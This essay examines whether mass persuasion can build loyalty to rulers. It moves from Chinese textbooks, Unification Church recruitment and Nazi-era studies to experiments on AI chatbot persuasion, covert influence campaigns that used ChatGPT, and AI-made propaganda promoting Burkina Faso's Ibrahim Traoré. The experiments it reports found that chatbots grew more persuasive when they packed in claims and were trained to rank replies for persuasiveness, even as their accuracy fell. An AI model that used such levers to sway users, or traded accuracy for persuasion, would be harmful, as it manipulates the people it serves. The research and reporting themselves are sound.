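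Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought better of how China was governed and were more sceptical of free markets. The books also changed their views on democracy, including how democratic they thought China already was. The government had set out these aims in advance, so the researchers did not choose which views to test after seeing the results. The reform had less effect on views about the environment and ethnic minorities, and the evidence that it changed students' behaviour was mixed.

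These students were among the best in the country at learning what examiners wanted, and some may have given the approved answers on the survey too. They had also grown up under the same government whichever textbook they used, so the study measures only the added effect of revising the message within an existing system. Huang found that Chinese students with more political education were no more satisfied with the system. This seems to conflict with the study's result, but it was only a correlation, and Cantoni and colleagues had a better design for measuring the effect of lessons. A few years of lessons can evidently shift the opinions of able teenagers, but the study does not show that they would make sacrifices for the party.

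### Who became a Moonie

Some religious movements reach far fewer people than radio or textbooks do but demand much more of them, and a few of their recruits give up careers, savings and old friends. The best known in the 1970s was the Unification Church, led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Newspapers called its followers Moonies, and many parents believed that the church had brainwashed their children. The word "brainwashing" dates from about 1950, when journalists used it for the methods by which Chinese communists seemed to change people's beliefs by force. Those methods had limited success with foreigners. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived the Korean War, 21 refused to go home.

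The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed more than 1,000 people who went to the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years, so fewer than 5% of the guests stayed longer. The proportion must have been far smaller among everyone whom members approached in the street, because the workshop guests had already agreed to spend days with the church.

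If the workshops had overpowered people's will, many more guests would have joined and fewer would have found it easy to leave. Barker also compared the recruits with guests who had declined and with people who had never attended, and the recruits did not seem especially weak or suggestible. She concluded that they had chosen to join, although they were under social pressure and the church did not always tell them everything.

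Despite these figures, the workshops may have done harm, and persuading even a tenth of a group of strangers to join a demanding religion is a remarkable result. Those who stayed met the definition of loyalty used here better than almost anyone in the radio studies. They worked long hours for little money and often let Moon choose whom they married. An intense group can produce real devotion in a small number of people, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the same treatment would work on everyone else.

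Besides argument, such a group offers mostly companionship. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched the same church win some of its first American converts. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) describes how people converted when their ties to members had become stronger than their ties to anyone outside. Some had found the doctrine strange and came to accept it only after the members had become their friends. From then on, rejecting the belief would also have meant losing those friends.

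Isolation makes this easier. Guests at a workshop have a full timetable and talk mainly to members, so a guest with doubts rarely meets anyone who shares them. Commitment also grows in steps. An invitation to dinner leads to a weekend, the weekend to a week, and the week to a longer course, and nobody has to decide all at once to change their life.

Freedman and Fraser (1966) showed that agreeing to a small request can make people much more likely to agree to a larger one. They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments have usually found smaller effects, and displaying a garden sign is a much smaller commitment than a religious vocation. Still, the householders who accepted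 the tiny sign had come to see themselves as supporters of road safety without hearing any new argument for it.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect weak results from mass persuasion. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that evolution can't have left people ready to believe whatever they are told. If trusting others had regularly harmed listeners, those who stopped listening would have done better, and communication would have died out. People therefore compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and shares their interests. A message that fails on both counts rarely convinces anyone. On this view, propaganda works mostly on people already inclined to agree, or gives them an excuse for something they wanted to do anyway.

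The backlash against Nazi radio fits this pattern well, as do several other cases Danning collects. Croats who could pick up Serbian radio gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalists. In the United States, the arrival of broadband increased racial hate crimes only in areas where racism was already more common. In Indonesia, political leaders' campaigns against the Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions gave the message some force.

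But saying that propaganda moves people who were "already inclined" explains nothing if the only evidence of their inclination is that propaganda moved them. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure the inclination beforehand. The two German studies used evidence of anti-Semitism from before the Nazis came to power, and in both, this earlier prejudice predicted where the propaganda would work best.

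The schooling results are harder to reconcile with Mercier's position. Voth told the *Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination has to be compatible with something people already believe, which is close to what Mercier argues. But children schooled under the Nazis grew up more prejudiced than their parents' generation, which would not have happened if teachers had only repeated what families thought. Schooling had the greatest effect where prejudice was already strong, but there is no sign that it caused a backlash in less anti-Semitic places, as radio did among adults.

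Mercier's own account of how people protect themselves suggests a reason. An adult in 1933 could compare a broadcast about Jews with decades of experience and with other sources. A child of ten had little experience to draw on, had good reason to trust a teacher who was right about arithmetic, and heard much the same from textbooks and the Hitler Youth. The defences Mercier describes depend on experience and other sources, and the regime reached these children before they had much of either. His case is therefore strongest for adults who hear a new message from a source they distrust, and weakest for children who hear only one side.

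His argument is also about what people believe, while rulers often care only about what people do. Broadcasting what the government will reward and whom it will punish can change people's behavior even if they are excellent judges of truth. For example, RTLM threatened Rwandans who refused to take part in the genocide, and listeners were right to believe the threats.

### What AI could change

Influence was strongest where rival voices were weak, as in Nazi schools and at weekend workshops in remote places. AI does not by itself weaken rival voices. A country where people can choose among several assistants, some of them foreign, has more rival voices than Germany had in 1935. But a government that permitted only one assistant would control textbooks, radio and much of the conversation about both, and AI would also make it easier to censor everything else. Such a monopoly would not guarantee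 belief, and losing it would not necessarily cause a revolt, since many East Germans watched West German television for years without rising up.

AI might make the most difference with children. The Nazis had to retrain or replace teachers, and a teacher who privately disagreed could still say something different in class. An AI tutor would give every child the approved answer and could identify which children doubted it. Barnes expected in 2021 that such tutors would indoctrinate children little better than existing schools do. The German and Chinese results suggest that even this would be enough to shift opinions. But a ruler who started with seven-year-olds would have to wait more than a decade for the first of them to reach adulthood, and longer for them to become a majority.

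AI can't give people a prior sympathy for a ruler, but it could find those who already have it and adapt the message to everyone else. Nazi radio broadcast the same speeches to places that welcomed them and places that found them repellent. An AI assistant could talk to one person about national pride and to another about pensions, and leave out whatever would provoke a backlash. The history of radio can't show whether this persuades more people than a single good message, so answering that question requires experiments with AI.

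Social pressure is the condition that would be hardest for AI to supply. Recruiters for the Rwandan militias lived nearby and could shame or threaten a man who stayed at home. A chatbot can't physically threaten him, though it could report him to someone who would. AI could more easily imitate the friendship that the Unification Church offered its guests. The Church needed several members to look after a handful of guests for days, which limited how many people it could recruit. A companion program could give that much attention to millions of people at once. But about 90% of the London guests were not converted, even though they had received this attention from people.

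## How far AI can change minds and move people to act

Experiments can partly show whether a chatbot persuades better than the people who looked after the Unification Church's guests. Researchers have good measurements of how much one conversation changes people's answers and some evidence on how long the change lasts. They know much less about how many people AI persuasion would reach.

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned either to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group that does something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the AI's effect is the chat group's change minus the control group's.

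On a 0–100 scale where 50 is neutral, an effect of 10 percentage points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Nobody did if everyone moved from 30 to 40, and everyone did if they all moved from 45 to 55.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 percentage points. Reading a 200-word message from the same model had a much smaller effect. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message.

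Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer's choices in post-training can therefore matter more than the size of the model, and users would have no easy way to notice them.

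The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 percentage points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The technique added less than 1 percentage point to the effect of the commercial models. Both a ruler and the ruler's opponents could use it without help from a leading AI company.

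Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in the effect.

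Tailoring AI messages to each person has so far made them very little more persuasive, although many people expect it to be the main way AI persuades. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 users' details as it wrote, and could not distinguish the effect of the tailored messages from that of generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result in the United States. In the much larger British experiments, three kinds of personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than 1 percentage point.

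These results don't settle what an assistant could do with years of someone's private conversations. The most detailed personalisation in the British experiments used the participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. The comparison group also received some tailoring, because a chatbot can respond to what a person says even if it knows nothing about them beforehand. Still, these experiments aren't enough to support the claim that personal data will make AI irresistible.

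Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Across all the models, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, that share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature they had tested would move people by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate, by their estimate.

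Making many claims seems to have made the models more persuasive and also led them to make more mistakes. Lying itself does not appear to have made them persuasive, since telling one model to invent its evidence did not make it significantly more so.

### Opinions of candidates

People can change their minds about a policy without changing their view of a leader. The closest test of whether AI can change attitudes to leaders is a set of election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later.

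The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate than on supporters. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 percentage points towards her in about six minutes. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), that is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. When the team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by up to 10 percentage points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

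The American effect may have been smaller because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump. If so, a ruler who has been on television every night for ten years would be harder to promote than a new one. The chatbots also persuaded people more when they discussed a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality, which is some evidence against the expectation that AI will build a personality cult. But voters in these countries could still hear the other side's view of the candidate's character, and the experiments can't show what children would believe if they had never heard it.

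Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on deceiving them about its purpose. But they had no reason to think it worked for a government, and they might have been more guarded if they had thought so.

Comparisons between AI persuasion and advertising are more reliable when the same experiment tests both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video supporting a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised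 it by an average of 20.3 points.

These numbers are larger than the others partly because they count people who moved into support, not the average distance everyone moved. The chats also took longer than the video, with a median of seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI, so some of their advantage may come from longer exposure.

Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall and xAI's Grok the least, but even Grok did better than the video. Chen and colleagues could not confirm that telling a model to use information always makes it more persuasive, and the instruction made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. No model in the first experiment refused to argue for its assigned side.

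### AI against human persuaders

Rulers already have human persuaders, such as party organisers, preachers and television presenters, so AI would change more if it persuaded better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with five groups of people in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

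The researchers tried to make the human side strong. They chose the best lay persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

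| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

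The debaters and the AI talked to different participants, and the researchers compared the results, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone hears both sides. The debaters were also strangers to the participants and communicated by typing. A friend or a local priest might do better, especially in person.

Most of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI did not seem to understand people more deeply than humans do.

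Participants were very poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. If a government used such conversations to mislead its citizens, we therefore couldn't count on them to notice at the time, but the experiment doesn't show how they would react if they discovered the errors later.

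The team also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, participants received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI were no more likely to give generously than the control group.

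A small effect that lasts most of a year after a single conversation is still surprising, and it makes it less likely that participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. In the larger British experiments of 2025, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, close to the third that remained in the American election experiment. These results suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, although no single experiment measured the same people both after one month and after most of a year.

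### Getting people to act

Some experiments have measured what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if participants went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

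Chats that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These are few data points for estimating a correlation, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, so the experiments could have missed a modest relationship.

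Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Its effect was 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for combining every strategy.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, an effect political scientists call persuasion. The signatures it gained came mostly from people who already supported the cause, an effect they call mobilisation.

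A leader can mobilise more supporters without gaining new ones. Suppose that 35% of adults support a president and a tenth of those supporters, or 3.5% of adults, would attend a rally. If an AI system persuades another tenth of his supporters to attend, the crowd doubles to 7% of adults, but his support is still 35%. Anyone who judged his popularity by the size of the crowd would wrongly think that it had risen sharply.

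Mobilising supporters could still change how other people behave. As in Kuran's model, a crowd twice as large might convince doubters that opposition is hopeless, so they would praise the president without liking him any better. AI could therefore increase compliance across a whole country by mobilising only the people who were already sympathetic.

Taking action might also make supporters more committed, as with the householders who accepted a tiny road-safety sign and later agreed to a large one. The petition experiments did not follow people long enough to test this. The closest evidence is the donation follow-up, which found no lasting effect.

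In their one test of effort, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants click up to 100 times to raise more money for the petition's organisers. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the money in these experiments was a bonus that participants had just received. Nobody had to risk a job, a friendship or their safety, so the experiments show that AI can prompt small acts but provide little evidence about whether it can persuade people to make sacrifices.

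### From a paid experiment to a population

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in research, usually for money. Those in the British conversations could leave after two turns but typically stayed for about six or seven, so many of them probably found the discussion interesting. But they had already set the time aside. Someone who opens an assistant to convert a recipe has not agreed to discuss immigration policy for fifteen minutes, and may close the window if the assistant brings it up.

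Messages usually differ much more in reach than in persuasiveness. A brilliant argument that 2,000 people read will change fewer minds than a mediocre one that reaches 20 million. For mass influence, a government's control of what people use every day may therefore matter more than the quality of its chatbot.

The experiments also dealt with one issue or candidate at a time. Someone who comes to agree with the government about rail fares may still despise it for corruption. Loyalty to a ruler would have to survive many such disagreements, and nobody has tested whether persuading people on one issue after another would produce that loyalty.

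There was no organised opponent either, whereas in an election each party's AI could cancel out much of the other's influence. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they know come from AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

### What real influence campaigns have reached

Covert influence campaigns give some idea of how hard it is to find an audience outside an experiment. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, published in 2024, described five that had used its models. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads and what impact it has, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda*.

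On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that OpenAI put the Iranian campaign in category 4 and the Russian one in category 5, the first it had ever rated that high. The Russian operators ran a fake research institute in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they were working for.

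KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators of one campaign said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish report followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country. In Bolivia, a fake recording about cutting off the water supply to La Paz led the government to issue a denial, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*.

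The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that they also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI found that planting stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. The campaigns reached their widest audiences through real newspapers and politicians.

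The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and their unwitting employees seem to have produced most of the institute's original content, so the rise from category 2 to category 5 doesn't prove that AI had become much better at persuading the public. The reports are also unreliable about results. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked the AI to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had nothing to do with them. A comment from a politician shows that a story spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

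OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches on its own systems, so more successful ones may have escaped notice. These operators were also foreigners who had to hide their identities. A government addressing its own citizens can put its message on every channel and in every school, and does not need to trick a newspaper into printing it.

### Multiplying the steps

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. It multiplies the shift in opinion straight after one conversation by the share of adults who have that conversation, the share of the shift that remains after a month, and the share that survives an organised campaign for the opposite view. The first column describes a contested election, and the second describes a state that controls every channel.

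| Step | Contested election | State controls every channel | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after one conversation | 10 pp | 10 pp | Largest shift measured in Canada and Poland, assumed here for everyone |
| Adults reached | 10% | 90% | Assumed |
| Shift left after a month | One third | One third | Measured in the United States, assumed elsewhere |
| Shift that survives organised opposition | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
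| Average shift among all adults | 0.17 pp | 2.7 pp | Calculated |

The average shift is 10 × 0.1 × ⅓ × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 for the election and 10 × 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.9 = 2.7 for the state. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but the shift is 16 times as large under the state because the state reaches more people and faces less opposition.

The starting figure of 10 pp is generous, since it comes from people who opposed the candidate and so had the most room to move. A shift of 0.17 pp could decide a very close election but would not create mass loyalty. A shift of 2.7 pp would also do little for a ruler who starts with 35% support and needs to gain more than 15 pp. But points on a scale don't convert directly into supporters. If many people were close to the midpoint, a small average shift could win over a larger share of them.

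The one-third figure may be too low for a state with full control. Participants in the American experiment went back to a country in the middle of an election campaign, and what they heard there may be one reason the effect faded. If the effect did not fade at all, the state's result would be 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 percentage points. This is still about half of what the ruler needs, if one point on the scale means one more supporter in every hundred adults.

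A state would probably repeat the conversation, though. Suppose everyone it reaches talks to the official assistant once a month, each talk adds 10 pp, and a third of the total shift remains when the next talk begins. Over time, the shift would approach 10 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 15 pp right after each talk and fall to 5 pp before the next. After allowing for the people the state does not reach and for the remaining opposition, the average shift across all adults would vary between about 12 and 4 pp.

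Weekly talks would produce a much larger shift. If the effect of each talk fades at a steady rate, about 76% of it survives each week (0.76⁴ ≈ ⅓), and the total builds up towards 10 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 42 pp. The average across all adults would be about 34 pp, easily enough for a majority on the same rough conversion. The two calculations assume the same AI skill and differ only in how often people talk to it.

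The weekly figure assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, so it is not a forecast. Later conversations would probably work less well, because people would have heard most of the arguments and those already persuaded would have less left to change in their views. People might also become irritated, like the Chinese readers of the adoring poem about Xi Jinping. But a person who relies on an assistant every day might come to trust it more each month, as Barnes suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the effect of repeated conversations. For a state with a monopoly, that effect matters more than any further improvement in how well AI argues.

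## Using AI to promote one leader

No ruler is known to have held weekly AI conversations with a whole population, but people already use AI to promote particular leaders. Some use it to make songs, images and videos that praise the leader, and others influence what an AI assistant tells its users about him. The richest example of AI-made praise is the cult of Captain Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. The evidence on assistants comes mostly from China and from Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X.

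### The songs about Ibrahim Traoré

Ibrahim Traoré seized power in Burkina Faso on 30 September 2022, aged 34, in the country's second coup of that year. He promised to win back territory from jihadist groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) describes how carefully Traoré echoes Thomas Sankara, the anti-imperialist president who died in a coup in 1987. In January 2023, Traoré gave French special forces a month to leave. He also moved closer to Russia, and in June 2026 he broke off diplomatic relations with France.

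The early AI material about Traoré was crude and had a modest audience. In August 2024, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* examined twelve French-language accounts that praised Vladimir Putin and the region's military rulers. At least eight seemed to pair AI-generated scripts and voices with footage stolen from news channels. One of the most popular videos, in which Traoré greets Russia's foreign minister, had about 80,000 plays.

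The audience became much larger in spring 2025. AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) describes fakes in which Beyoncé, Justin Bieber and Pope Leo XIV admire Traoré. A song in the cloned voice of the imprisoned singer R. Kelly passed two million views in about two months. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* reports that more than 26 million people watched and shared a speech Traoré never gave, in which he asks why a continent so rich in minerals is poor.

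Other fakes credit him with achievements. *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré*, by the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, lists claims that he had paid off the national debt, launched Africa's first electric cars and abolished taxes. But government debt was about 61% of GDP in 2023, and the 2025 budget law introduced new taxes. One popular video shows a cow saving him from a bomb by standing in the road.

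These view counts can mislead. New Lines Magazine found that the 100 most viewed videos in its TikTok sample had 144 million views, but two thirds of the accounts it selected promoted rival generals in Sudan. On YouTube, where it looked only at Traoré, the ten most viewed videos on each of five channels had 5.2 million views altogether. A view doesn't show where the viewer lives or whether they liked the video, and one fan can account for dozens of views.

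Some of the fakes aren't flattering. In March 2026, dozens of TikTok videos with the same AI voice claimed that Donald Trump had arrested Traoré, although Traoré had appeared in public twice that week. The videos drew more than 3 million views, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ibrahim Traoré «arrêté par Trump»* (2026).

### Who makes them

Some of the makers probably work for the government. A Burkinabè communications specialist, who spoke to AFP anonymously for his safety, said that the junta has an online propaganda unit, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, which operates "like a digital army". He ruled out direct Russian control of the unit but said that Russia amplifies its message. An American researcher, also anonymous, pointed to reports of Russian links, especially in campaigns aimed at Ghana and Nigeria. Both gave informed opinions, but AFP published no documents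 to support them.

Other makers want money. Several accounts that New Lines Magazine studied sell courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. Two accounts in the DFRLab sample advertised a marketing agency, and a related YouTube channel interrupted its news of Traoré to promote a furniture cleaner. Some makers are sincere admirers, such as a 27-year-old Kenyan who runs the channel The Sahel Informer and thinks people who use AI shouldn't invent things.

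Nobody has established how much of the material comes from each group. This matters because a cult that fans and advertisers produce for their own reasons would continue even if the government stopped paying for it. It would also be harder for the government to control, because someone who earns money from views has as much reason to post about Traoré's arrest as about his triumph.

Opponents of other rulers use the same tools. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that a study by the Timbuktu Institute in Dakar found AI propaganda on every side of the war in neighbouring Mali. Supporters of Tuareg separatists invented a fighter called Azzghim, whose tirades against Russian forces spread widely. Jihadists made AI posters. The Russian forces and the Malian authorities used AI far more systematically, and some of the videos the institute identified had nearly five million views. Bakary Sambe, the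 institute's director, thinks AI amplifies existing divisions in Mali rather than creating new ones.

### Admirers abroad

Much of the praise is in English, while most Burkinabè who follow the news do so in French or a local language. AFP's American source thought the campaigns were meant to spread the cult to English-speaking neighbours. Traoré was already popular there. At the inauguration of Ghana's president on 7 January 2025, months before the R. Kelly song, at least 21 heads of state were present, and one Nigerian columnist judged that Traoré probably received the loudest ovation. The celebrity videos can't have caused the cheers, though cruder AI material was already circulating.

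The cult then spread much further. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noticed a sudden influx of posts about Traoré in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands in April 2025, and in Indonesia from late June. Many came from pages that had abruptly changed their subject, including a fashion influencer's page and a comedy account. One page began as "Italia for Black Lives" and was inactive for two years before it became "African Diaspora International".

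In Papua New Guinea, a Facebook account posted a video praising Traoré as a model of new leadership while the prime minister faced a vote of no confidence, and users shared it more than 8,000 times. Indonesians contrasted him with their own president, whom they thought weak in tariff talks with Trump. People in both countries were praising a foreign leader to complain about their own governments. They owe him no taxes or military service, and they can stop posting if he disappoints them. Their admiration is real, but it falls well short of loyalty as defined here.

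Many of these admirers also know that the videos are fake. A law student in Nairobi told New Lines Magazine that the clips "speak to a truth I feel inside" even when they aren't real. A viewer of the invented speech wrote that if this was AI, then AI should lead. Fact-checks and labels would hardly change their minds, because their admiration never depended on the videos being real. For the same reason, the videos may not have changed their minds either. The student, for example, was already angry about how Africa's leaders behave.

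### What Burkinabè think

Burkinabè are the only people whose loyalty could keep Traoré in power, and there are few surveys of their views. Afrobarometer, a network that runs face-to-face surveys across Africa, has asked them several times whether the army should govern the country.

| Survey | Reject army rule | Accept army rule | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 50% | Not reported | Long rule by Blaise Compaoré |
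| 2012 | 62% | 24% | The same |
| 20 September–12 October 2022 | 25% | 66% | Two coups, the second during the survey |
| 2024/25 | No survey | No survey | AI videos of Traoré spreading |

Acceptance of army rule in Burkina Faso rose by 42 percentage points between 2012 and 2022. AI can't explain this rise, because nobody was yet making convincing AI videos of Traoré, and most of the public had barely heard of him. *Burkina Faso citizens reject military rule* (Afrobarometer, 2014) provides the 2008 and 2012 figures, and *Les Burkinabè partagés entre la gouvernance démocratique et le régime militaire* (Loada, 2024) provides the 2022 figures.

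The same 1,200 people were much less willing to accept a strongman. In 2022, 68% opposed abolishing elections and parliament so that the president could decide everything, and 70% wanted to choose their leaders through regular, free elections. So Traoré began with a public that would accept soldiers in government but mostly did not want the kind of rule he went on to establish. According to BTI (2026), there will be no elections until at least July 2029. Africa in Fact's *Broken promises* reports that in April 2026 he told people on state television to forget about democracy.

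If AI had made Burkinabè loyal to him personally, that 68% should have fallen. Nobody outside the government can say whether it has. Afrobarometer (2026) lists 38 countries for the 2024/25 round, including Mali but not Burkina Faso. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin ran a phone survey in Burkina Faso in September 2025, but their project page, *Public opinion on military coups in West- and Central Africa*, gives no results.

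Fear could still distort the answers to a new poll. Researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Mali, using direct questions for some and a list experiment for others. They found that support for the military government was large but that direct questions substantially overstated it. Burkinabè have at least as much reason to be careful. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, report that the junta has abducted opponents and forced critics into the army. According to Global Issues' *Burkina Faso* (2025), four journalists disappeared in the summer of 2024, and the authorities later said they had enlisted them.

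### What else could explain his support

Traoré would probably have supporters without AI. France had been the colonial power and then propped up Compaoré for decades, so expelling its troops was popular in its own right. Opposition to army rule also fell by 40 points in Mali and 36 in Burkina Faso, according to Africa Confidential, which suggests causes that the two countries share, such as the war and disappointment with elected governments. Yekple and Mitkov argue that most Africans who back a coup want the army to remove a bad leader and then hand power back. On that view, much of Traoré's support was for a temporary intervention, and he has not yet handed power back.

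He also has some results to show. Engels's *Burkina Faso* discusses reforms, including a new mining law, and the silencing of activists. MyJoyOnline cites World Bank figures showing extreme poverty fell by almost two percentage points to 24.9% in 2024, although inflation rose from 0.7% to 4.2%. A farmer who is slightly better off may credit the government without having seen any videos.

He has achieved the least on security. On 4 July 2026, al-Qaeda's local affiliate killed about fifty soldiers and volunteers and looted several camps, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso : Un groupe armé islamiste a ciblé des civils* (2026) reports that an armed group linked to al-Qaeda killed at least 27 civilians in two attacks in the north in September. In late November, around twenty people were killed at one base near the Togolese border, according to a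 security source quoted in PressAfrik's *Burkina Faso*. Neither the ministry of war nor the army's general staff commented on the November attacks.

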